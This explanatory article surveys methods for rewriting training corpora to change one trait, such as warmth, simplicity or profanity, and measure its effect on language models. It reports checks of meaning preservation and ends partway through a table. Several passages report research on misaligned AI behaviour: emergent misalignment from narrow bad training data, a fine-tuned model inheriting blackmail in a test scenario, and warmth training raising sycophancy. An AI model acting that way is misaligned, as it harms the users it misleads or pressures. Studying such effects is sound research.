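# Rewriting training data to isolate the effect of a single trait on a language model's behavior

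## Why rewrite training data to study one trait?

A language model learns to produce text from examples, and researchers often want to know how a single trait of those examples affects the model. For instance, training on friendly answers might only make a model friendlier, or it might also make it less accurate. To find out, researchers can rewrite the training text to change only that trait, train a model on each version, and compare their behavior.

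Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, on an enormous body of text until the model predicts well how a text continues. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, and is the usual way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers have rewritten the body of text, or corpus, used at both stages.

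Suppose someone asks whether you can freeze cooked rice. A plain answer might be "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed container and eat it within a month." A warm answer might be "What a good idea! Yes, you can. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed container and eat it within a month. Happy cooking!" The trait is the one attribute of the text that the researcher wants to change, in this case warmth. The researcher wants to preserve the content, which is what the text asserts, advises or does, including how certain it is. The plain answer is the source text, and the rewriter is the person, fixed rule or language model that turns it into the warm answer.

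A careless rewrite can easily change more than the intended trait. For example, "Don't worry, your rice will be fine! Just pop it in the freezer" is warm, but it drops the advice about cooling and adds a promise. If a model trained on thousands of such answers then gave poor advice, nobody could tell whether the warmth or the missing instructions caused it. An unintended change in content like this is called content drift. The broader term, off-target change, covers every unintended difference, whether in content, length, grammar or a second trait. Even the better version has off-target changes, since it is eight words longer than the plain one and praises the question.

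### Comparing corpora that already exist

Finding two corpora that already differ in the trait would take less work than rewriting one. In 2023, Agrawal and Singh used such corpora to study reading difficulty, which they measured by Flesch Reading Ease, a score based on the length of sentences and words. Models trained on harder text, such as Wikipedia, did better than models trained on easier text, such as children's books.

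An encyclopedia and a children's book differ in much more than difficulty. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that topic breadth, register (how formal the language is) and discourse structure all vary along with difficulty. A model trained on picture books might fail a question about photosynthesis because the books don't cover the topic, not because their sentences are short. This problem is called confounding, which means that the feature being studied varies with other features that could produce the same result. Matching the two corpora on topic would help, but a researcher can only match on differences that someone has thought to measure.

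Velasco and Roque had a language model simplify a set of web pages paragraph by paragraph, which gave them two parallel corpora on the same subjects. In their example, "As the sunset cast its warm orange glow over Manila Bay" becomes "The sunset gave Manila Bay a warm, orange light," which barely changes the meaning. But the people in the original relax and enjoy a peaceful view, while in the simplified version they sit and enjoy a view. Velasco and Roque compare the process to lossy compression, which keeps the core information but loses some nuance.

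### Removing the examples that show the trait

Another shortcut is to delete the documents that have the trait from a single corpus. A researcher studying profanity could remove every document that contains a swear word, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full corpus.

The makers of C4, a large web corpus, used a filter of this sort to discard any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that in a sample of 100,000 discarded documents, only 31% fell into clusters of largely sexual material. Other clusters concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The filter also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labeled African American English, against 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English. The filtered corpus therefore contains less profanity, but also less medical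 text and less African American English. Comparing a model trained on it with one trained on the full corpus cannot show which of these changes caused a difference in behavior.

A second problem is that removal may have little effect on the behavior. In 2026 Rosser and Lee tested this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They took a version that its makers had not yet fine-tuned into an assistant and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. To save money, they used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then chose seven behaviors that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the starting one, including heavy use of bold type, giving both sides of every question, a liberal lean, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

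For each behavior, Rosser and Lee scored every training example by how much it seemed to contribute. One method gave a judge model (a language model that scores text) the example and a description of the behavior. A more elaborate method, EK-FAC, used gradients (the signals that drive weight changes in training) to estimate how much each example influenced the model's answers. They removed the top-scoring 10% of examples, and in a second pass the top 25%. Each time, they retrained the model from the same starting point and asked it 100 test questions per behavior. They compared the results with those of a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

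Except for refusal, targeted removal generally did no better than random removal. In the most striking case, the model kept using the phrase about valid feelings as much as before. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", so a 10% cut was far more than enough to remove them all. One scoring method appeared to reduce talk of ethical theories, but that retrained model also scored like the original, unfinished model on every other behavior. The training run had apparently done little to turn the model into an assistant, which is a good reason to measure other behaviors besides the one being studied.

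The scoring methods may have been bad at finding the responsible examples. Rosser and Lee tested this by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model fine-tuned on the mixture shows emergent misalignment, meaning that training on bad advice in one narrow area leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It gave such answers 18.72% of the time. Removing a random half of the data lowered the rate to 13.94%. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge model ranked highest lowered it to zero, and 5,837 of those were financial advice. The judge model can therefore find the responsible examples when they are distinct from the rest. Using EK-FAC to choose the examples lowered the rate only to 12.15%, so its failures on the seven behaviors are less informative.

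Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model already had most of the seven behaviors from its earlier training, which included assistant-style text. If so, almost any fine-tuning on conversations would bring out the whole assistant character, including its habits. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviors, though some were weaker. Refusal did not increase with the coding data alone, but it returned when Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples. These results come from one fairly small model and a 1% sample of its fine-tuning data. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier stage of the same model, before it had been trained on so much assistant-style text.

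Removing data has worked better when the target is knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of models' pretraining data. Even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of specialist papers, those models did noticeably worse on a test of the subject than models trained without the filter. A possible explanation is that a fact appears in a limited number of documents, while a manner of speaking is spread thinly over nearly all of them. For a trait spread this way, a whole document may also be too large a unit to filter. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) studied traits that pass from one model to another through text with no visible connection to them, and found that filtering out individual tokens worked much better than filtering out whole examples.

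The most direct argument for changing text over deleting it comes from an experiment in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026 (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, described above). The team fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers written by a stronger Gemini model, and the result inherited some odd behaviors, including a reluctance to believe that the year was 2026. In 734 of the prompts, an answer mentioned a date. When the team replaced the Gemini answers to those prompts with answers from other models, the date confusion went away. When they removed the prompts instead, almost nothing changed. A set of 540 role-playing prompts gave the same pattern for a different behavior, blackmail in a contrived test scenario. After deletion, the model seems to rely on whatever related examples remain, whereas replacement gives it examples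 of something else to do. But the team swapped entire answers, so tone, facts and reasoning all changed together, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one trait.

Replacement does not always change the behavior either. Rosser and Lee also tried removing the double asterisks that mark bold type in their training text, a rewrite that changes almost nothing else. The share of answers containing bold type did not fall, though this measure is coarse, since a model could use half as much bold type in each answer and score the same. This is a failure for a developer who wants less bold type, but a researcher learns from it that bold type in those examples probably has little or no effect on the model's use of bold type in this setting.

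### The ideal comparison

What researchers would like to do is easy to state. Take one starting model and two corpora that are identical, document for document, except that the first has the trait and the second lacks it. Train on each by the same procedure and measure the same behavior in both resulting models. The difference is the effect of the trait:

effect = E[B(M(C₁))] − E[B(M(C₀))]

C₁ is the corpus with the trait, and C₀ is the corpus without it. M(C) is the model trained on corpus C, and B is the behavior, such as the percentage of factual questions the model answers correctly. E is the average over training seeds, the random numbers that set each run's data order and initialization. Averaging is necessary because two runs on the same corpus with different seeds yield slightly different models. If the models trained on warm text averaged 70% and those trained on plain text averaged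 74%, the effect of warmth on accuracy would be minus four percentage points. The formula gives an average treatment effect, the mean difference in an outcome between two conditions that differ only in the treatment. Each version of the corpus, together with the models trained on it, is called an arm, a term from clinical trials.

No real rewrite produces two corpora that differ only in the trait. Making text warmer adds words, and those words often make claims. "Don't worry" is friendly, but it is also a claim that there is little to worry about. The measured difference therefore mixes the effect of the trait with the effects of everything else the rewriter changed, and how much that matters depends on how faithful the rewrite is. The choice of baseline needs as much thought as the rewrite. A language model that rewrites human text introduces its own typical vocabulary and tidy grammar,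 so comparing warm rewrites with the untouched originals partly compares two authors. Even if the rewrite and baseline are both sound, the result applies to one model, one corpus and one rewriter, and extending it to warmth in general requires further argument.

### Two earlier versions of the idea

Social psychologists faced the same difficulties in 1960, when Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum wanted to know what people in Montreal thought of English and French speakers. Playing recordings of different people would have mixed the effect of the language with the effect of the voice. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* quotes their solution, now known as the matched-guise technique. Four bilingual men each recorded the same passage of philosophical prose in both languages. Listeners heard these eight recordings mixed with two others and believed they were hearing ten different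 men. Since the speaker and the message were the same, a difference between one man's two ratings should reflect the language. Both English and French Canadian listeners rated the English versions more favorably.

A few years later, Preston (1963), in *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices*, in effect raised the problem of off-target change. A person who switches languages may also change pitch or delivery, and may then seem less intelligent for reasons unrelated to listeners' opinions of French. Preston therefore recruited only people who habitually used both languages in similar settings, and assumed that the rest of the voice stayed constant. The results were less consistent than those of 1960, as two speakers of the same sex and with the same kind of French often produced rating differences in opposite directions. With only one speaker, or only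 one rewriter in the case of a rewritten corpus, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the treatment or from whoever delivered it.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied this approach to training data in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They studied classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on tasks that included telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Such programs pick up accidental clues, like the genre of the film. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of each review while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. When it was trained on both sets, it classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited reviews correctly, and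 genre no longer helped to predict the verdict. A rewrite for warmth or simplicity also follows the rule of changing as little as possible, but it is supposed to preserve what the text says, whereas these edits changed it.

The workers did not agree on what that rule required. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared where they had replaced or inserted words. Both workers had edited only about a quarter of the places that either had edited, and only 16% in the longest reviews. There are evidently many ways to change one thing about a text, and a rewriter has to pick one.

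## How is a corpus rewritten so that one trait changes?

Researchers have used four kinds of rewriter, ordered here from least to most free to change the text: fixed rules, human editors, models trained for the task, and general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction. A rule can alter only what its author listed, while a language model writes a new text and may alter anything. More freedom makes it possible to change subtle traits like warmth, but makes unintended changes harder to rule out.

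### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a short program that makes the same change wherever it applies. It might put every letter in capitals, add an emoji to each answer, or swap each word on a list for its partner. Everything else stays identical, so adding an emoji to the rice answer can't remove the advice about cooling. Anyone who reruns the program on the original text gets the same rewritten corpus.

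Rules can fail because they ignore context. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, tried two rule-based tools on a sentence that begins "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", to change the woman to a man. AugLy produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". "Her" can become either "his" or "him", and AugLy used the wrong one. The other tool, TextFlint, changed nothing. A model trained on many sentences like AugLy's would learn bad grammar along with the change of gender. Word lists also have gaps. Some leave out "Black" and "white", for instance, because these words so often describe colors.

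Rules suit traits that depend on particular words or characters. Warmth is harder to capture this way because nobody can list the words that make an answer warm, although some experiments on warmth have used a rule to insert a stock compliment. Even a rule that keeps every word may change how a model processes the text, because models read tokens, and a word in capitals usually splits into more and rarer tokens than the same word in lower case.

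### Human editors

Human editors can read the sentences they change, and an instruction to change as little as possible limits their edits. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers 65 cents per revision to reverse the verdicts of film reviews, and each revision took about five minutes. They left out the longest 20% of reviews to keep the task manageable, then spent four weeks reading every revision and rejected about 2% as spam or because the verdict had not changed. At 65 cents per 300-word passage, editing the 1.57 billion words that Velasco and Roque simplified would cost about $3.4 million, so human editing is realistic only for small fine-tuning sets.

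Editors may also change only some of the ways a text shows a trait. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examines these incomplete edits. For example, an editor asked to make a curt answer warmer might add a friendly opening and leave the rest curt. An experiment on such a corpus would measure the effect of friendly openings rather than of warmth as a whole.

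Small edits can also produce text that few people would write. To make a positive film review negative, one of Kaushik and colleagues' workers turned a "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one and put sarcastic quotation marks around the remaining praise. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits yield simplistic changes, and they built a system that makes larger, more natural ones. Adding its rewrites to the training data improved classifiers that label text as positive or negative, in some settings more than human edits did.

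Howard and colleagues wanted a better classifier, so extra variety was welcome, but for a researcher who wants to isolate one trait, each extra change is another possible cause of the result. Exact edits don't fully solve this problem, because they can leave awkward wording, which is also an off-target change that a model can learn. How far to go toward natural text depends on whether extra changes or awkward wording would distort the result more.

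### Trained rewriters

A model trained to rewrite text is faster than a person and more flexible than a rule. Training examples are hard to find, though, because the same text rarely exists both with and without a trait. Back-translation, a technique from machine translation, creates the missing pairs. Suppose a researcher has warm reviews and plain reviews, but none in both forms. The model turns a warm review into a rough plain one, and is then trained to reproduce the original from the plain version and the label "warm". Because a person wrote the original, the model learns to write naturally. It does better if the rough version kept the original's content, but the method doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve any particular detail.

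Boureau, Smith and colleagues (2019) used back-translation in *Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting* to control several attributes at once, and added a setting that adjusts the balance between preserving content and changing style. Their attributes included sentiment and product type. Changing either one changes what a review asserts, so good performance on that task is weak evidence of how well such a model would keep content fixed while changing warmth.

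Qian and colleagues used a more expensive method, paying for matched pairs. Over five months, 524 crowd workers helped produce 98,583 examples in which a person's gender, race or age had changed. The team used these to train a 406-million-parameter model called the perturber, which takes a text, a word to change and a target group. It turned the kissing sentence into the grammatical "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek". Its outputs were closer to human rewrites than those of either rule-based tool.

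The perturber's mistakes are harder to spot than a rule's. In a passage about Queen Victoria, both the perturber and the human editor replaced her with a King Victor who never existed. Qian and colleagues accept such invented history, but it would be unacceptable in a study of factual accuracy. The perturber also corrected a misspelling inside a quotation but kept the "[sic]" that marked it. In another text, it changed an eleven-year-old to a twenty-year-old, as requested, but also capitalized "i" and "march". Such corrections probably do little harm in one sentence, but over a whole corpus they make the text cleaner, which changes a second trait.

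### Prompted language models

Most researchers now describe the change in plain language and have a general-purpose model make it. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite web pages in styles such as "like Wikipedia" to make pretraining more efficient. This method needs no matched pairs, works for any trait someone can describe, and produces fluent text. However, nothing in the method itself holds the text's other traits fixed, so only the instruction and later checks guard against unwanted changes.

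The table shows the plain rice answer from earlier ("Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed container and eat it within a month") after each method has made it warmer. The rewrites are invented, and each includes the kind of error its method tends to produce.

| Method | Warmer version | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Great question! Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed container and eat it within a month. 😊 | Every question now gets the same praise |
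| Human editor | Yes, of course. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed container and enjoy it within a month. | "Of course" implies that the answer is obvious |
| Trained rewriter | Yes! Cool it for an hour, freeze it in a container and enjoy it within a month! | "Within an hour" became "for an hour", and "sealed" is gone |
| Prompted language model | You absolutely can, and it's a lovely way to save yourself some cooking! Cool the rice within an hour, tuck it into a sealed container in the freezer, and enjoy it within a month. You'll be so glad you did. | A new benefit, a promise, and more than twice the length |

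The prompted version is the warmest and most natural. It keeps all of the original's advice but adds two claims.

### Choosing texts and writing the instruction

A prompted rewrite starts with the choice of source texts. Researchers usually balance these by type, because warmth may matter more in a reply to a worried patient than in a reply about code. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, began with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They sorted these into six types (refusal, factual, creative, technical, advice and other) and sampled equally from each, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size. Advice was the rarest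 type, at under 3% of their conversations. It had 2,667 examples, so they used no more than that from any other type.

This balance depends on accurate sorting, and both teams sorted by simple text patterns. Ibrahim and colleagues counted any answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, which would include an answer that offers condolences.

The instruction has to describe the trait and specify that everything else stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all facts, copy code, equations and quotations exactly, add no emojis or new bullet points, and avoid making the answer much longer. They then listed what to add, including empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the word "we". Some of these additions change content as well as tone, like "Don't worry" in the rice example. Validating a feeling, for instance, means calling it reasonable, so even a rewriter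 that followed the instruction perfectly would change what some answers assert.

Sample rewrites inside the instruction need the same care. Velasco and Roque told their rewriter to omit no essential details and gave it three examples of good simplification. The first explains how "green plants and some other organisms" use sunlight to make food, but its simplified version mentions only green plants, which gives the rewriter a small loss of content to imitate. The paraphrasing instruction in *Perturb Your Data* (2025), a work on watermarking training data, forbids removing information, adding information, and adding any interpretation that the original does not imply. Similar wording would also suit a neutral rewrite.

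### Why whole documents turn into summaries

The next decision is how much text to give the rewriter at once. Velasco and Roque gave theirs, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, one paragraph at a time because it tended to summarize when given several.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) compared rewriting hospital notes whole with rewriting them in chunks of about 150 words. On notes of more than 2,000 words, a Llama model preserved 31% of the facts when it rewrote the whole note and 79% when it worked in chunks. A Mistral model improved only from 72% to 78%, so the benefit of chunking depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. The sample of notes was small, and another language model judged which facts had survived.

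Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of retaining and combining information from a long input. Another cause is probably the models' training data, in which many long documents are followed by a short summary and few by a full-length restatement. A single paragraph is about as long as an ordinary answer, so the model can restate all of it without writing an unusually long reply.

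When a document is rewritten in chunks, a passage from the middle may not make clear who "she" is or which test a number belongs to, and the model then tends to guess. In Liu and colleagues' long notes, the share of rewritten facts that the original supported fell from 90% to 87% for Llama, and from 96% to 94% for Mistral. In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), GPT-4 rephrased stories well up to about 50 clauses, so the researchers split longer stories and supplied the missing context by including a summary of the story so far with each later part.

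After rewriting a document in pieces, the researcher can put the pieces back together. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) splits documents into passages of up to 350 tokens and merges them again after rewriting. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) rewrites one paragraph at a time and keeps the original headings. Velasco and Roque trained on separate paragraphs, so a model could not learn from either of their corpora how one paragraph leads to the next.

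### Filtering, matching and training

Some rewrites will fail. When Velasco and Roque's rewriter received only the heading "MAHATMA GANDHI", it wrote a passage about Gandhi, so they skipped very short paragraphs. They also skipped paragraphs over 1,500 tokens, which were mostly tables and lists, and rejected any output less than half or more than one and a half times as long as its source. The prompted rice answer would fail this test because it has 40 words and its source has 18.

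A length check can catch summaries and rambling but not a changed number. To find that kind of error, somebody has to compare the rewrite with the original. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 of their warm answers by hand. Even if all 50 were faithful, the error rate in the whole set could be as high as 6% (at the 95% confidence level), which would mean over 200 faulty answers.

When one version of an item fails, the researcher should drop that item from every corpus, as Velasco and Roque did. If the rewriter failed most often on legal text and the researcher dropped those items only from the simplified corpus, the original corpus would contain more legal text, and topic would again vary along with the trait. Dropping items everywhere keeps the corpora parallel, but the results then apply only to text that the rewriter can handle. Adding versions also increases the losses. If each of five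 versions has an independent 4% failure rate, the researcher loses about 18% of the items.

Length is harder to equalize. After filtering, Velasco and Roque's original corpus had 2.00 billion tokens and the simplified one had 1.71 billion. Each batch held the same number of paragraphs, so both models made the same number of weight updates, but the model trained on the simplified corpus learned from about 15% less text. Cutting the original corpus to match would remove content from that corpus only. A researcher could instead generate several rewrites of each item and keep the one closest in length to the source, but for simplification this would favor less simplified rewrites, since simpler text is often shorter.

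The last step is to train every arm with identical settings. Shi and colleagues used the same LoRA configuration and varied only the data. Velasco and Roque also used the same training seed for every pretraining run. Using a single seed removes one difference between the arms, but the results cannot be averaged over seeds.

### Rewriting at several levels

A rewriter can also produce several strengths of a trait. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, had a large Llama model rewrite Reddit comments at five levels of each of 19 attributes. For formality, according to *Counterfactual Attribute Synthesis*, a web page explaining the method, the levels are extremely casual, somewhat casual, neutral, somewhat formal and extremely formal. Li and colleagues state the goal as three conditions, which in slightly simplified notation are:

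s(y′) ≈ s(y),  A(y′) ≈ l,  Aₖ(y′) ≈ Aₖ(y) for every other attribute k

Here y is the original comment and y′ is its rewrite at level l of the attribute being changed. The function A measures that attribute, Aₖ measures any other attribute, and s gives the meaning apart from the attribute being changed. The rewrite should therefore keep the meaning, reach the requested level and leave all other attributes unchanged.

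Li and colleagues used these comments to train small models that recognize each attribute. Researchers could also use this kind of data for a dose-response test, training a model on each level and checking whether its behavior changes in step with the trait. Side effects of rewriting in general, such as words the rewriter tends to overuse, should be about equally strong at every level, so they would be a poor explanation for an effect that grows from one level to the next.

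Off-target changes that grow along with the trait remain a problem. *PrefPalette* includes one comment about an unnamed symptom at five levels of supportiveness. The least supportive version has 57 words, the neutral one 18 and the most supportive 49, so length does not rise steadily with supportiveness in this example. But the claims about the symptom also change. In the neutral version, the symptom is common and "can be an issue", while in the most supportive one it is more common than people think and can be very hard to live with. The small models identified which of two versions had more of an attribute over 98% of the time. This confirms that the levels differ, but not that they differ only in that attribute.

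Shi and colleagues tested four levels of warmth, but they varied the system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) rather than the training data. As the prompt became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell steadily, from 91.5% to 89.6%, 87.8% and 86.1%. A small Llama model showed no trend, scoring 39.0%, 43.6%, 39.4% and 39.0%. The prompts also differed in the priorities they set. The coldest told the model to focus on accuracy, while the warmest left accuracy out and made emotional connection the highest priority. Some of GPT-4o-mini's decline may come from this change in priorities.

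### Changing only the request

When fine-tuning a model on requests and answers, a researcher can also keep the answers and rewrite only the requests. In experiments on insecure code, researchers kept the flawed code but gave the user a harmless reason for wanting it. Both versions of the data contain the same answers, so the answers can't differ in length, grammar or facts. This method can test the effect of the user's tone or purpose, but not that of an answer's warmth.

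The same answer can mean something different after a different request. Kaushik and colleagues encountered this in a second task, where workers rewrote one sentence of a pair and left the other untouched. "Students are indoors" follows from a sentence that puts the students in a lecture hall, but it becomes false if a worker moves them to a soccer field. A classifier trained on the original pairs lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on pairs with a rewritten first sentence. Those workers changed the meaning deliberately, but a careless rewrite of a request can do so by accident. "Eat it within a month" is good advice about rice in the freezer, but it becomes dangerous if the rewrite puts the rice in the refrigerator. So someone has to check that each answer still fits its new request. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each pair, and discarded about 9% of the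 data.

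## How well do rewrites keep the meaning fixed?

How well a rewrite keeps the meaning fixed depends on what counts as the same meaning. Two texts can state the same facts, state them with the same confidence, or match in everything a reader would take from them. Each standard is harder to meet than the one before.

### Three levels of sameness

The loosest standard is that both texts report the same facts: the same people, things, numbers and events, with nothing added or dropped. "Reheated rice may cause food poisoning" and "Reheated rice causes food poisoning" meet this standard because they name the same food and the same danger, even though rewriting the first as the second removes the doubt.

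A stricter standard requires the rewrite to match the source on how certain a fact is, how often and how widely it holds, and whether one thing causes another. To test this, Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests looking for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. If "roughly 1.5 percent water" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent fits the source but makes the rewrite false. A reviewer can apply this test without knowing the true value, and it works equally well when "some streams" becomes "all streams". Applying it in reverse catches claims that the rewriter has weakened.

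The strictest standard is that both texts have the same implications for a reader. Suppose 100 people eat reheated rice. "Ninety-five of them stayed well" and "Five of them fell ill" are true in exactly the same situations, so they state the same facts and make the same commitments, but the first is reassuring and the second is a warning. Nobody can list all of a text's implications, let alone check that a rewrite keeps them. A model may still learn some of them, because knowing what sort of person wrote a text helps to predict it.

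A rewrite meant to isolate a trait should preserve both the facts in a text and how confidently the text states them, because the degree of certainty is part of the content. It usually can't preserve every implication, since many traits matter because they change a reader's impression.

A rewrite can keep a statement but change how certain it sounds, so facts and certainty need separate scores. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for model-written versions of clinical text, measures how many of the source's statements survive and, separately, how many of those keep their original degree of uncertainty. A rewriter that kept 90 of 100 statements, but only 63 of those at their original certainty, would score 90% on the first measure and 70% on the second.

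### Some traits are partly made of content

Changing capitalization or spelling almost never changes the content. "COOL IT WITHIN AN HOUR" gives the same advice as the lower-case version, even if it looks like shouting, and "colour" means the same as "color". The exceptions, such as "Polish" and "polish", are few enough to list.

Profanity can be only partly separated from a text's meaning. "It's damn cold in there" makes almost the same claim as "It's cold in there", but "those damn inspectors" passes judgment on the inspectors. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* used a language model to rewrite answers about encyclopedia topics with frequent swearing. The author's checklist for rejecting bad rewrites includes other changes that can accompany the swearing, such as hostility toward the reader, insulting descriptions of people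 and places, and speculation that was not in the source.

Rewriting for simplicity can also change the meaning. A rewriter can often replace a rare word or split a long sentence without losing much, but details take up words and may get cut. In one of Velasco and Roque's examples, a panel of technical experts convened by an institute of the American Chemical Society became "an independent group of experts". The simpler version is accurate but omits who convened the panel. Explaining a difficult phrase can add a claim. A fragment about someone "said to have sworn, under duress" became a statement that the person "didn't really mean it", which is an interpretation. The rewriter also dropped "said to have".

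Warmth, hedging and sentiment are even harder to change without changing the meaning, because they are partly content. This is clearest with hedging, where changing "will" to "may" weakens the claim. A researcher who studies hedging can therefore keep the facts fixed, but not how strongly the text commits to them. Changing the sentiment can change even the facts, as in the reversed film reviews described earlier.

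Warmth combines features that barely affect what an answer asserts, such as contractions, exclamation marks and the word "we", with validation, which does affect it and can make an answer false. For example, "Your worry makes complete sense" is wrong if the user fears that microwaved rice is radioactive. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the journal version of the warmth experiment described earlier, defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. By this definition, a warm rewrite has to change what a text implies. If a model trained on validating answers agrees with users' mistakes more often, this may be because its training answers contained more agreement. A researcher could test this by making two warm versions of the corpus, one with only friendly wording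 and one that adds validation.

### What the training studies report

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite both sides of the training conversations, making the users more skeptical and direct and the answers warm and calming. They reviewed 100 random examples by hand and judged that 95 had kept their content. The table compares this check with those of three other training studies.

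| Study | Trait | Rewritten set | Check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warmth | 3,667 answers | Comparison of 50 random answers with their sources | No count of faults given alongside the check |
| Cheung and Yang | Direct, skeptical users; warm, calming answers | 3,069 examples in the main set | Manual review of 100 random examples | Content preserved in 95% |
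| *Profanity causes emergent misalignment* | Profanity | About 2,000 answers after filtering | Two reviews by language models, then 30 answers checked by hand | Many rewrites rejected; the 30 were satisfactory |
| Velasco and Roque | Simplicity | 1.71 billion tokens | Automatic similarity score for each paragraph | 79% scored at least 0.8 |

These results cannot rank the four rewriters, because each check measured something different. The 95% is a share of people's yes-or-no judgments, while the 79% is the share of paragraphs that passed a threshold on an automatic score. For that score, a small model turns each paragraph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1.

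Velasco and Roque's examples show that the 79% is not the share of rewrites that kept their meaning. In a passage about wildlife in cities, "there is no evidence that this is happening" became "this is not happening", which turns a lack of evidence into a denial, yet the passage scored 0.94. Rewriting "his bark is worse than his bite, he is bad-tempered but harmless" as "This person is grumpy, but he won't hurt you" was faithful but scored only 0.38. Some low scores did mark real failures. One rewrite answered the question "Can you think of other cases where a government has addressed its previous wrongdoing?" with "Yes, there are several examples." instead of rephrasing it. Another replaced a line about wages with a reminder that the simplification should follow the specified format.

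Cheung and Yang also report that a Claude model agreed with their judgments about content in 96% of cases. This agreement rate is not a second, independent estimate of how often the content survived. A model that approved every example would have agreed with the human judgments 95% of the time, so the 96% figure is little evidence about whether Claude could find the five failures.

The author of the profanity rewrites called them "hit or miss" at first, then had two language models compare each one with its source and kept only those that passed both reviews. One reviewer was the same AI that had written the rewrites, so the reviews were less independent than they might appear. The reviewers also rejected many rewrites that the author considered acceptable. The high rejection rate is not a bad sign for the final corpus, because every answer in it had passed two comparisons with its source,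 whereas a spot check leaves most of a corpus unread.

### What a check of 50 can show

Suppose that a share p of all the rewrites is faulty, and a reviewer picks n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

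For a sample of 50, p is 5.8%, which gives the limit mentioned earlier of about 210 of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm answers. For the 30 profane answers, p would be 9.5%, or about 190 of 2,000. To rule out a fault rate above 1%, a reviewer would need to check 299 rewrites and find no faults. Cheung and Yang's five faults in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 11.3%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the limit for 50 clean answers doubles to about 12%. The limit also applies to the average fault rate across the whole corpus, so the rate for one type of conversation could be higher. Ibrahim and colleagues balanced their conversations across six types, so a random 50 would include about eight answers that give advice. If all eight were clean, the limit for advice would still be 31%, and added reassurance probably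 changes the meaning most in that type.

The effect of a 6% fault rate depends on what the faults have in common. In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, replacing about 7% of the answers, all on the same subject, was enough to remove a model's confusion about the date. Errors that bias a model in different directions would probably affect it less than errors that all bias it in the same direction.

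### Rewriting tends to make text more certain

One common error, changing how certain a claim sounds, mostly goes in the same direction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a different audience, turning the scientific findings into newspaper prose and the radiology sentences into plain language for patients. A judge model then compared each rewrite with its source, without being told which was which, and decided which expressed more certainty.

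| Task | Share of rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewrite a finding as news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% to 38.3% |
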